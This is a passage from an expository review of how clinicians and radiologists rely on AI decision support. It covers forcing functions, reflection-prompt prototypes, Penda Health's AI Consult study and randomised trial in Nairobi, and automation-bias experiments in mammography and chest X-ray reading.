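All three designs in the meal experiment eventually gave people one recommendation and the reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller criticises forcing functions because they make people consider other options but give information only about the AI's choice. He proposes software that helps people test their own hypotheses by giving them the evidence for and against each one.

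In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills compared the two approaches in a small experiment with 11 physicians (the experts) and 10 medical students (the novices). The participants worked on real cases of forearm fractures in children. One tool recommended and explained a single diagnosis and treatment. The other let users propose and compare several possibilities and gave feedback on each. Everyone used both tools. Hospital specialists wrote all the output in advance and built errors into three of the 12 cases.

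The effect of the tool did not differ significantly between novices and experts on any measure, including accuracy and confidence. With 21 participants, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference. The largest difference in performance was on the cases with errors. It was medium-sized (0.57 standard deviations) but quite compatible with chance. de Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that novices did worse without a recommendation because they lacked the knowledge to test hypotheses well, but the note on their results defines positive and negative scores in a way that implies the opposite. The study justifies running a larger one, but it provides little reason to give novices and experts different tools.

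*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes another study with medical students and clinicians, which was still collecting data when the paper was written. Participants diagnose ten cases. They receive a single recommendation for the first five and two competing diagnoses for the other five, with a persuasive argument for each diagnosis. Because the single recommendations always come first, practice could affect the comparison.

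### Reflection machines

Pim Haselager and colleagues propose a "reflection machine", software that asks professionals questions about their decisions without making suggestions of its own. *Reflection Machines* (2023) describes how it could question a medical expert about a planned decision and point to data or arguments that fit that decision badly. A hospital could run it alongside ordinary advisory software.

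Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, argues that questions engage physicians more than explanations do and leave the judgement to them. The evidence he cites comes from related designs. In one experiment, people judged better when explanations were phrased as questions. In another, physicians who saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis were no more accurate, although they liked the chance to reflect. He also warns that frequent questions could become a nuisance.

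Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) have since built a working prototype and shown it to specialists. As described in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, they copied a system that clinicians already use to choose treatments for chronic low back pain, which predicts how well each treatment will work for the patient, and added five questions. In one, clinicians were told that the patient, at 47, was close to an age threshold of 50, and asked whether age mattered in this case. Another was more general: "Does the prediction change your initial judgement? If so, why?"

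Six spine experts tried the prototype and gave interviews. They generally did not think the questions would help them reflect, because the questions covered things they already considered or thought unimportant. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders when concentration drops, such as at the end of the day, and for teaching novices how the software works.

One of the questions shows how a good prompt might also help experts separate justified overrides from intuitive ones. It asked when the patient had earlier surgery. Earlier surgery lowers the predicted benefit of another operation by 15% to 25%, but the system did not account for its date, and an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter. A clinician who knows the date has information the system lacks and a sound reason to depart from the prediction. The question would give no such reason to a clinician who merely dislikes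 the prediction.

Whether it does so in practice is unknown. Fischer and colleagues asked clinicians for their opinions and did not measure their decisions. They propose a questionnaire on how much a tool made people think, but the experiments with meals and writing tasks both suggest that users' answers would need to be checked against their decisions. Having a language model write the questions can also introduce errors. In Fischer and colleagues' trials, a few questions mentioned facts, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data.

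### Lay people in short tasks

The two large experiments tested people recruited online, in sessions of about 15 minutes in one and an hour in the other. Some participants made little effort, and the researchers excluded 49 of the 260 people who signed up for the meal experiment because they repeatedly chose ingredients that were not on the plate. Only the fracture study, the interviews with spine experts and the unfinished diagnosis study involved professionals.

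Experience could change the results in either direction. An expert has more knowledge to draw on than a layperson, so she may benefit more from a pause. But she also has a stronger first impression, and may use the pause to find reasons for it. Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to carry over to experts, who also use mental shortcuts and have biases. This is a reason to test the designs on experts, but it doesn't show that they will work.

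Professionals may also repeat a task far more often than participants in an experiment. Waiting 30 seconds is a minor irritation over 12 meals, but a professional who made 100 such decisions a day would spend 50 minutes waiting. De Jong points out that employers usually buy AI to save time, and that a competitor can sell the same advice without the delay. People may also learn to answer a familiar prompt without thinking, much as doctors learn to dismiss alerts. Single-session experiments cannot detect this, but field studies such as the one of AI Consult in Kenyan clinics are better suited to it.

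### When the expert's own intuition is wrong

Most of the designs are meant to stop people trusting the machine too much, so they may do little for people who trust their own judgement too much, and could make the problem worse. If a confident expert has to ask for advice, she may never see it. If she has to wait for it, she has time to become attached to her first idea, and may then read the explanation only for support. If she has to decide first, she has already committed herself to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that people who then saw the AI disagree would become curious about its reasons, but their combined results cannot show how often this happened. Trials in which doctors give a diagnosis before seeing one from a language model address this more directly.

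The prompts used by Ghosh and colleagues encourage people to doubt the AI's plan, which someone who distrusts the AI already does. To counter intuitive override, a forcing function would have to raise some doubt about the expert's own answer, for instance by asking which facts do not fit it. Reflection machines come closest because they question whatever decision a professional is about to make, whether it came from the software or was her own.

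### Do prompts tell professionals that they lack competence?

Questioning an expert's own judgement is open to de Jong's objection that a prompt to reason independently presupposes that the person would not do so otherwise. That assumption may be reasonable for a novice, but an experienced professional may find the prompt tedious, or take it as doubt about her competence, and ignore it. Software that adapted to each user would have to assess her competence, which would take away some of her control over her work. It is also unclear who should decide which people receive prompts.

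De Jong raises this as an open question and gives no evidence that professionals do take offence. The closest evidence comes from the spine experts, who complained that they learned nothing new from the questions. They said a useful question must address something outside their standard reasoning and be one they can answer and act on. Such a question would be harder to take as an insult. Needing a check also doesn't imply a lack of skill, since confidence can mislead real experts too.

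One possible reply is to prompt the expert only when she and the software disagree. The prompt can then state a fact about the case without judging the person. In the earlier example of 100 cases, she would see 30 prompts, and the software would be right in 20 of them, a far better rate than that of most drug alerts. She would see no prompt in the five cases where both were wrong. A larger problem is that the software can detect a real disagreement only if she records her answer before seeing the advice, and that requirement is a forcing function in all 100 cases. If the software showed its advice first and prompted her only when she rejected it, agreeing would always be easier, and the design would encourage automation bias.

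Another reply is to choose by case rather than by person. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing functions only on the small share of decisions where they are likely to help, such as those where the AI is uncertain, which would also save time. But they would also consider the user's need for cognition, which brings back the assessment of individuals that de Jong worries about. Relying on the AI's uncertainty would also miss cases where it is confident but wrong.

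Professionals could also decide for themselves when to receive prompts. That respects their autonomy, but if they choose case by case, they will seldom ask for prompts when they feel sure, which is when intuitive override happens. They might do better to choose in advance, since that requires them to admit only that they get tired. A clinician could, for instance, switch the questions on for the last two hours of a shift, when the spine experts thought reminders would be most useful.

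## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, advises its clinicians through AI Consult, an assistant that uses one of OpenAI's language models. Clinicians had to ask the first version for advice, and in many visits they didn't. Penda then built a second version that checked every visit automatically, but found that clinicians could still ignore its advice.

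Most users are clinical officers, mid-level practitioners who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and a year's supervised internship. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

### The version that waited to be asked

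Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. The clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose the kind of feedback she wanted, such as a short summary or a management plan. The software sent her notes, without the patient's name, to the language model and displayed the reply, which she could act on or ignore.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits. Use must have reached that level late, because Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that it rose from 4% to 47% across 258,106 visits between February and October 2024.

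Obong’o and colleagues also gathered the views of 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers. Clinicians chose whether to consult the tool at each visit, and might not do so if the case looked familiar. Six staff described keeping it for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten described using it occasionally, often to confirm a decision. This leaves quick, intuitive judgements unchecked, because the familiarity that produces them also leads clinicians not to consult the tool. Obong’o and colleagues concluded that designers should look for alternatives to tools that clinicians must choose to consult, since overconfident clinicians will not consult them.

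Distrust probably explains little of this. Clinicians rated about a third of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. They did complain that the model sometimes recommended drugs they could not get in Kenya, and that it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

Clinicians who did ask for advice often left their notes unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which the clinician had requested the most detailed feedback. The clinician made no changes in 62% of them. The panel found a safety concern in the original notes of 547 visits, and the clinician removed or reduced the risk in 118 of these. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and the clinician followed it at least partly in 67 of them. An earlier audit of 100 visits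 by Penda's own staff had found no such advice.

The researchers calculated that clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice, which is worse than if they had accepted advice at random. But when the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most involved an omission, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. Clinicians followed that kind of advice by sticking to their plan, so a clinician who always kept her first judgement would seem to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Other cases were clear automation bias, as when a clinician prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic on the model's recommendation.

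### A version that checks every visit

Penda introduced the second version of AI Consult in January 2025. It runs in the background, and each check produces a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or leave unopened. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can keep her decision, so it is an interruptive alert rather than a hard stop.

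Even a yellow alert can change a decision. Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow box appeared, advising her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. The alert drew her attention to the fast heartbeat in her own notes, which a cold did not explain well, without giving her a diagnosis.

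Penda first considered running the checks only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then, and they found it uncomfortable to change what they had said. The final design runs a check whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on. The advice then arrives after the clinician has formed a judgement but, ideally, before she has told the patient.

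Testing also showed that a red alert about one field could appear while the clinician was still typing in the next. Acknowledging the alert counted as leaving the field she was typing in, which triggered a check of her unfinished notes and often another red alert. Penda's engineers changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

Penda set the thresholds between the colours by writing examples of each into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, missing details of the patient's history also triggered one. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed Penda's way of working too much, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. Once the tool was in use, clinicians reported alerts about tests that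 their clinics could not do. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Irrelevant alerts like these lead to alert fatigue, and Penda could remove them by rewriting the instructions.

Penda added the yellow bell and the green tick later. Its first design had only the red window, but testing produced many worthwhile corrections that were not serious enough to justify an interruption. The first design also displayed nothing when the model found no problem, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming, a delay the green tick removed.

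Replies began arriving too late only in real use, when many clinicians were using the system at once. Penda's staff noticed the delay while watching clinicians at work, and engineers rewrote the code to bring the average wait below three seconds. Penda also preferred the fast model GPT-4o to slower reasoning models, which might have handled difficult cases better. A 30-second wait was a cognitive forcing function in the meal experiment, but Penda expected that clinicians in a busy clinic would go ahead without the advice if they had to wait for it.

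### The left-in-red rate

Penda needed to know whether clinicians were acting on the red alerts. If a clinician changes her notes after an alert, the software checks them again, and the colour usually improves. The "left in red" rate is the share of all visits in which the last check in at least one category is still red.

The rate means little without a comparison, because clinicians also correct their notes without prompting. From 30 January 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", which checked the notes and recorded the colours but displayed nothing. Penda could then see how many problems clinicians left unresolved without an alert.

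At the start, 35–40% of visits in each group were still rated red when they ended. Over the first month, the clinicians who saw the alerts did only slightly better than those who did not. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, but forcing clinicians to acknowledge them had hardly changed what the clinicians did.

Korom and colleagues give three possible reasons why a visit was left in red. The clinician did not see the alert, did not read it, or read it and decided against it, and only the last is a considered override. OpenAI attributes the early results to clinicians not realising how important the red alerts were. But the slow replies occurred in the same month, and the red alerts did not appear reliably. During that period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and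 another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

### Coaching, peer champions and individual feedback

From 1 March Penda trained and coached its clinicians as well as working on the software. Each clinic had a peer champion, a high-performing colleague who described how he or she used the tool and coached others. At training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Some clinicians routinely wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, when no alert could help, so coaches asked them to write during the visit.

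Penda also sent each clinician in the alert group her left-in-red rate and told her which tenth of her peers she fell into. Many were surprised by where they ranked. A ranking can show a clinician that colleagues with similar patients act on more alerts than she does, though she still can't learn from an alert how often she was wrong to dismiss earlier ones.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the alert group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Penda had made the software faster and more reliable shortly before, so coaching may not explain the whole drop. Not all clinicians responded. Among the tenth of clinicians who left the fewest visits in red, the rate fell from 20% or less to zero, but the clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged.

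Ranking people by this rate is risky because a clinician can rank higher by agreeing with the model even when it is wrong. When independent physicians later rated a sample of visits, they found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of those where the diagnosis stayed red, compared with 35.3% for yellow and 20.5% for green. The colours were informative, but the raters found no clinically meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses that stayed red. For the choice of tests, the error rate was around 30% for every colour.

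One clinician complained that the tool turned red whenever she prescribed an injection, even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Her override was sound, but it would have counted against her if clinicians were judged by their number of overrides. Reviewing a sample of each clinician's overrides would be fairer, though it would take much more reviewer time.

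### Fewer errors in the notes

The study compared the two groups across 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the reduction in clinically meaningful errors among clinicians who saw the alerts, relative to those who did not.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
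|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

The gains in diagnosis and treatment appeared only after coaching began, which fits the fall in the left-in-red rate. But the margins of error for the two periods overlap, so the physicians' ratings alone do not prove that coaching caused the gains.

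The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. That implies treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the alerts and 49% with them. The raters applied a demanding standard and often disagreed. After correcting for chance, their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only fair (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect).

Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of their visits in which the first check in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the group without the tool it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. The clinicians may also have learned what to write in their notes to avoid alerts. By the end, their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the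 other group. Probably both happened, since alerts about treatment also fell, and more thorough notes explain that less easily.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks. Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

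OpenAI was helping to assess a use of its own product. It paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and the writing. It had also advised Penda on developing the tool. The random allocation and the blinded ratings offer only some protection against bias.

### The randomised trial

A trial followed almost immediately, this time funded by the Gates Foundation. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the second version of AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

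The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned the patients without knowing which officers had the tool, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment reversed the raw difference, probably because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one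 without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The estimate is weak evidence of a benefit because it depends so much on the adjustment.

The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the tool made no significant difference to how often officers correctly gave or withheld antibiotics for feverish patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

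Red alerts provide the most direct evidence of how officers used the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them.

| Panel's judgement of 1,000 red alerts | Share |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 4.2% |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Officer followed it partly | 57.3% |
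| Officer did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Officer's decision about the advice justified | 28.4% |
| Officer's decision about the advice not justified | 71.6% |

Officers departed at least partly from the advice in 805 cases. Even if these included all 284 justified decisions, the panel judged at least 521 of the departures, or 65%, to be unjustified. So in most of these cases officers were leaving good advice wholly or partly unused rather than overriding bad advice.

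However, the panel judged from written records, and an officer may have known something she did not write down, such as that the patient could not pay for a test. An officer who followed only part of a recommendation may also have accepted the diagnosis and run out of time for the rest, rather than refused to give up her first impression. The figures show a great deal of under-reliance, but not how much of it was intuitive override.

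### Why better records did not mean fewer treatment failures

The trial was too small to detect the benefit that might have been expected from the earlier study, because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If failures instead fell by 13%, in proportion to treatment errors, there would be about 12 fewer among 4,693 patients, compared with about 47 fewer if they halved. The researchers also mention an unexpectedly low failure rate, but the comparison group's rate was 2.0%, as they had planned for. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the radio network NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

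Most errors in primary care may also do no visible harm within two weeks. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet in the trial only one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. Many common illnesses get better even if the clinician chooses the wrong drug, and some errors cause harm only months later.

Whether patients seek further care can be a misleading measure of how well they were treated. Korom and colleagues found that patients given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. If a tool leads clinicians to withhold unnecessary antibiotics, more dissatisfied patients could therefore return for another visit.

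Voluntary use would have weakened any effect further. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, because the researchers wanted to test the tool under routine conditions. Officers may have engaged with the tool less than in the earlier study. The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, with no sign of the three extra minutes that clinicians had previously spent.

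The comparison group also had some exposure to the tool. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access. Earlier experience with the tool may have mattered more, because the trial began in the same network four days after the previous study ended. Unless the researchers kept the old groups, many officers in the new comparison group had just spent 11 weeks using the tool and kept whatever they had learned from it.

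The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with a different AI tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Community health workers, who have less clinical training than doctors, examined a patient, wrote a plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient before rating the original and revised plans, without knowing which was which. Other doctors, at a university and a teaching hospital, rated some of the plans from the notes alone.

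The doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but those who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's advice and the first group's judgments were both based only on what the health worker had written. If the worker had missed a symptom, a revised plan could look more coherent without suiting the patient any better.

The Nigerian health workers were also poor at selecting among the model's suggestions. The model made an average of 3.75 suggestions per patient, and these were about as likely to move the worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought them closer to the doctor. This is far from appropriate reliance, and closer to the expert in the earlier example of 100 cases who switches at random.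 The physicians who rated Penda's visits had only the records to go on, so the improvements they found could be partly of this kind. However, Abaluck and colleagues studied a different tool and less-trained workers, and the workers' plans never determined anyone's treatment, so the result is not conclusive evidence about what happened in Nairobi.

The sample was so small that the trial could have produced this result whether the tool worked well or did nothing for patients.

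### Mid-level clinicians and an older model

These results may not apply to senior doctors. Clinical officers have shorter training and treat every kind of illness, so the tool's advice is more likely to contain something they do not know. A specialist has less to learn from that advice and may have more information that the tool lacks.

OpenAI has since released more capable models than GPT-4o, and a newer one would probably give better advice. In the trial, though, reviewers considered nine out of ten red alerts sound, and officers fully followed only one in five. A better model could correct the few bad alerts, and officers might come to trust it more over time, but it would not by itself make them act on the good ones. A better model has more to offer in Kano, where the advice was often no improvement. Even there, when Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the doctor had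 recorded, its feedback improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

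## Radiologists reading scans with AI advice

Unlike Penda's clinical officers, radiologists specialise in interpreting medical images. They read many similar scans, and much of their skill is recognising patterns quickly. AI tools learn to recognise patterns in the same kinds of images, and most offer the radiologist a second opinion rather than deciding alone. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. In experiments, radiologists have followed wrong advice and made poor use of good advice.

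### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how 27 radiologists responded to wrong advice. The radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

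The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
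| Nearly 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more serious than it was. They typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten. They seem to have followed the AI partly because they rated it so much higher than themselves, whereas Skitka's students had followed an aid they underrated.

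Radiologists in all three groups also chose a different category for about a fifth of the mammograms where the suggestion was right. If the percentages describe the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time.

### What simulated advice can show

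Inventing the suggestions let the researchers study many errors in a short experiment. A real system that was rarely wrong would have needed far more mammograms to produce as many errors. The large drop in accuracy is good evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead even a very experienced radiologist.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the radiologists never read mammograms without advice. They would have misread some of the 12 anyway, and nobody knows how many. The design also cannot show whether the advice did more good than harm. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a good screening tool, and invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced.

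*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each figure rests on just 30 ratings, but they suggest that experience partly protects readers from being misled by false alarms.

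An AI can also mislead radiologists by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that where people look is part of the problem. Skitka's students made similar omission errors.

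AI support can still improve screening overall. Sánchez describes MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme, which used a real AI system. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. They correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. The trial compared two ways of organising screening, so the gain does not show how well individual radiologists judged the AI's advice. Some may still have made errors by following it, even though radiologists with AI support found more cancers overall.

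RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists safeguards that Dratsch proposed, including showing the AI's confidence, teaching radiologists how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled offer little support for showing the AI's confidence.

### AI predictions on chest X-rays

A much larger experiment found that radiologists gave AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper revised in November 2025, studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays of past patients. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw only the X-ray or also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory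 results, none of which the AI had used.

The AI gave a probability that each possible abnormality was present. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, as a 2026 version of *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* states.

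The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make the radiologists significantly more accurate. They also took 4% longer. The clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the panel's verdict.

Distrust is unlikely to be the main reason. Before starting, the radiologists learned how the AI had performed in earlier research and saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

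On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they ruled out an abnormality with high confidence, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed those who had been confident, usually correctly, that there was no abnormality.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.87, whereas an ideal reader would give each a weight of 1. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

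An invented example shows how the mistakes combine. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist combines her estimate with the AI's, using the two weights from the experiment, and her hospital's records show how often the condition was present for each pair of estimates.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's estimate from the X-ray | 20% | 40% |
| AI's estimate | 1% | 30% |
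| Radiologist's estimate after seeing the AI's | 14% | 50% |
| Correct estimate, according to the records | 3% | 33% |

The calculation uses odds, the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. For patient B, the AI's estimate of 30% is well above the usual 10%, so on its own it is evidence of disease. It raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.9. The weights are exponents, so the AI's weight of 0.26 reduces that factor to about 1.4. The radiologist's own odds are 2/3, which their weight of 0.87 changes to about 0.70. Multiplying 0.70 by 1.4 gives odds of about 1, or a probability of about 50%.

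But the radiologist's 40% estimate already reflects the shadow that the AI detected. When an X-ray looks this suspicious to her, the AI usually gives a figure above 30%, so 30% is mildly reassuring and she should lower her estimate. Instead, she counts the shadow twice and raises her estimate. With patient A, she adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make her less accurate than she was without it, because her estimate still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from treating the two estimates as independent. Simply persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire. If she gave both estimates full weight and still treated them as independent, she would be nearly right about patient A, at 2%, but would put patient B at 72%.

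The researchers tested the account by using it to sort the radiologists' unaided readings into three groups. In about a quarter of the readings, it predicted that the AI would help, and the radiologists' estimates moved 11 percentage points closer to the panel's verdict. In about a fifth, it predicted harm, and the estimates moved four points further away. In the rest, where the effect could go either way, they moved three points further away. Weighted by group size, these changes average almost exactly zero. The account predicts the direction of the effects better than their size, since it implied a gain of only three points in the first group, where the actual gain was 11. The researchers also did not preregister this analysis.

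Patient B shows that a radiologist can rely too much on the AI in a particular case while giving it too little weight in general, so the chest X-ray experiment does not contradict the mammogram one. The radiologists in the mammogram study also had more reason to defer to the AI. Most were new to mammograms, and they received a single suggested category after ten correct suggestions in a row. The radiologists reading chest X-rays received a probability instead.

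### Advice that displaces the patient's history

Radiologists have good reason to depart from the AI's advice when they have information it lacks, such as the patient's clinical history. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely explanation, but without one cancer becomes more likely. An AI that is given only the image cannot make that distinction.

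*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a 2026 working paper from the business school INSEAD, found that AI advice can weaken the benefit radiologists get from a patient's clinical history. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history improved their readings most in the cases where it was most informative. When they also saw the AI's prediction, their readings moved further from the best available answer in those same cases.

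Some reduction in the value of the history is reasonable, because a radiologist needs other clues less if the AI makes the image easier to interpret. But the reduction was about 2.6 times what the researchers calculated to be rational. It occurred in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in every group of radiologists except the most skilled. The radiologists in these groups engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

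Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI did not significantly change the value of the patient's history on average. The average could still hide a loss of value if the loss occurs mainly in the minority of cases where the history matters most. If the INSEAD result holds up, hospitals cannot assume that a doctor who has information the AI lacks will use it to correct the AI, because the advice may draw her attention away from that information.

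### Giving each case to one reader

Because radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement poorly, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether hospitals would do better to divide the cases between the AI and radiologists. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. When the AI predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent, its prediction improved the radiologists' readings, but the AI alone was more accurate than a radiologist using it. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it.

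One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, made a similar argument in a 2025 editorial with the physician Eric Topol, which called for radiologists and AI to have separate roles. RSNA (2025) quotes Rajpurkar saying that the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence". If radiologists never see the AI's advice, they can't follow it blindly or dismiss it out of habit.

Under this arrangement, no radiologist would catch the AI's mistakes in cases where it was confident. Radiologists would also learn that a case without a prediction was one the AI was uncertain about, which could change how they read it. The calculation assumes that radiologists keep making the same mistakes when they combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement. If they learned to do this correctly, many more cases would be best read by a radiologist with AI.

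### What doctors do when the AI disagrees

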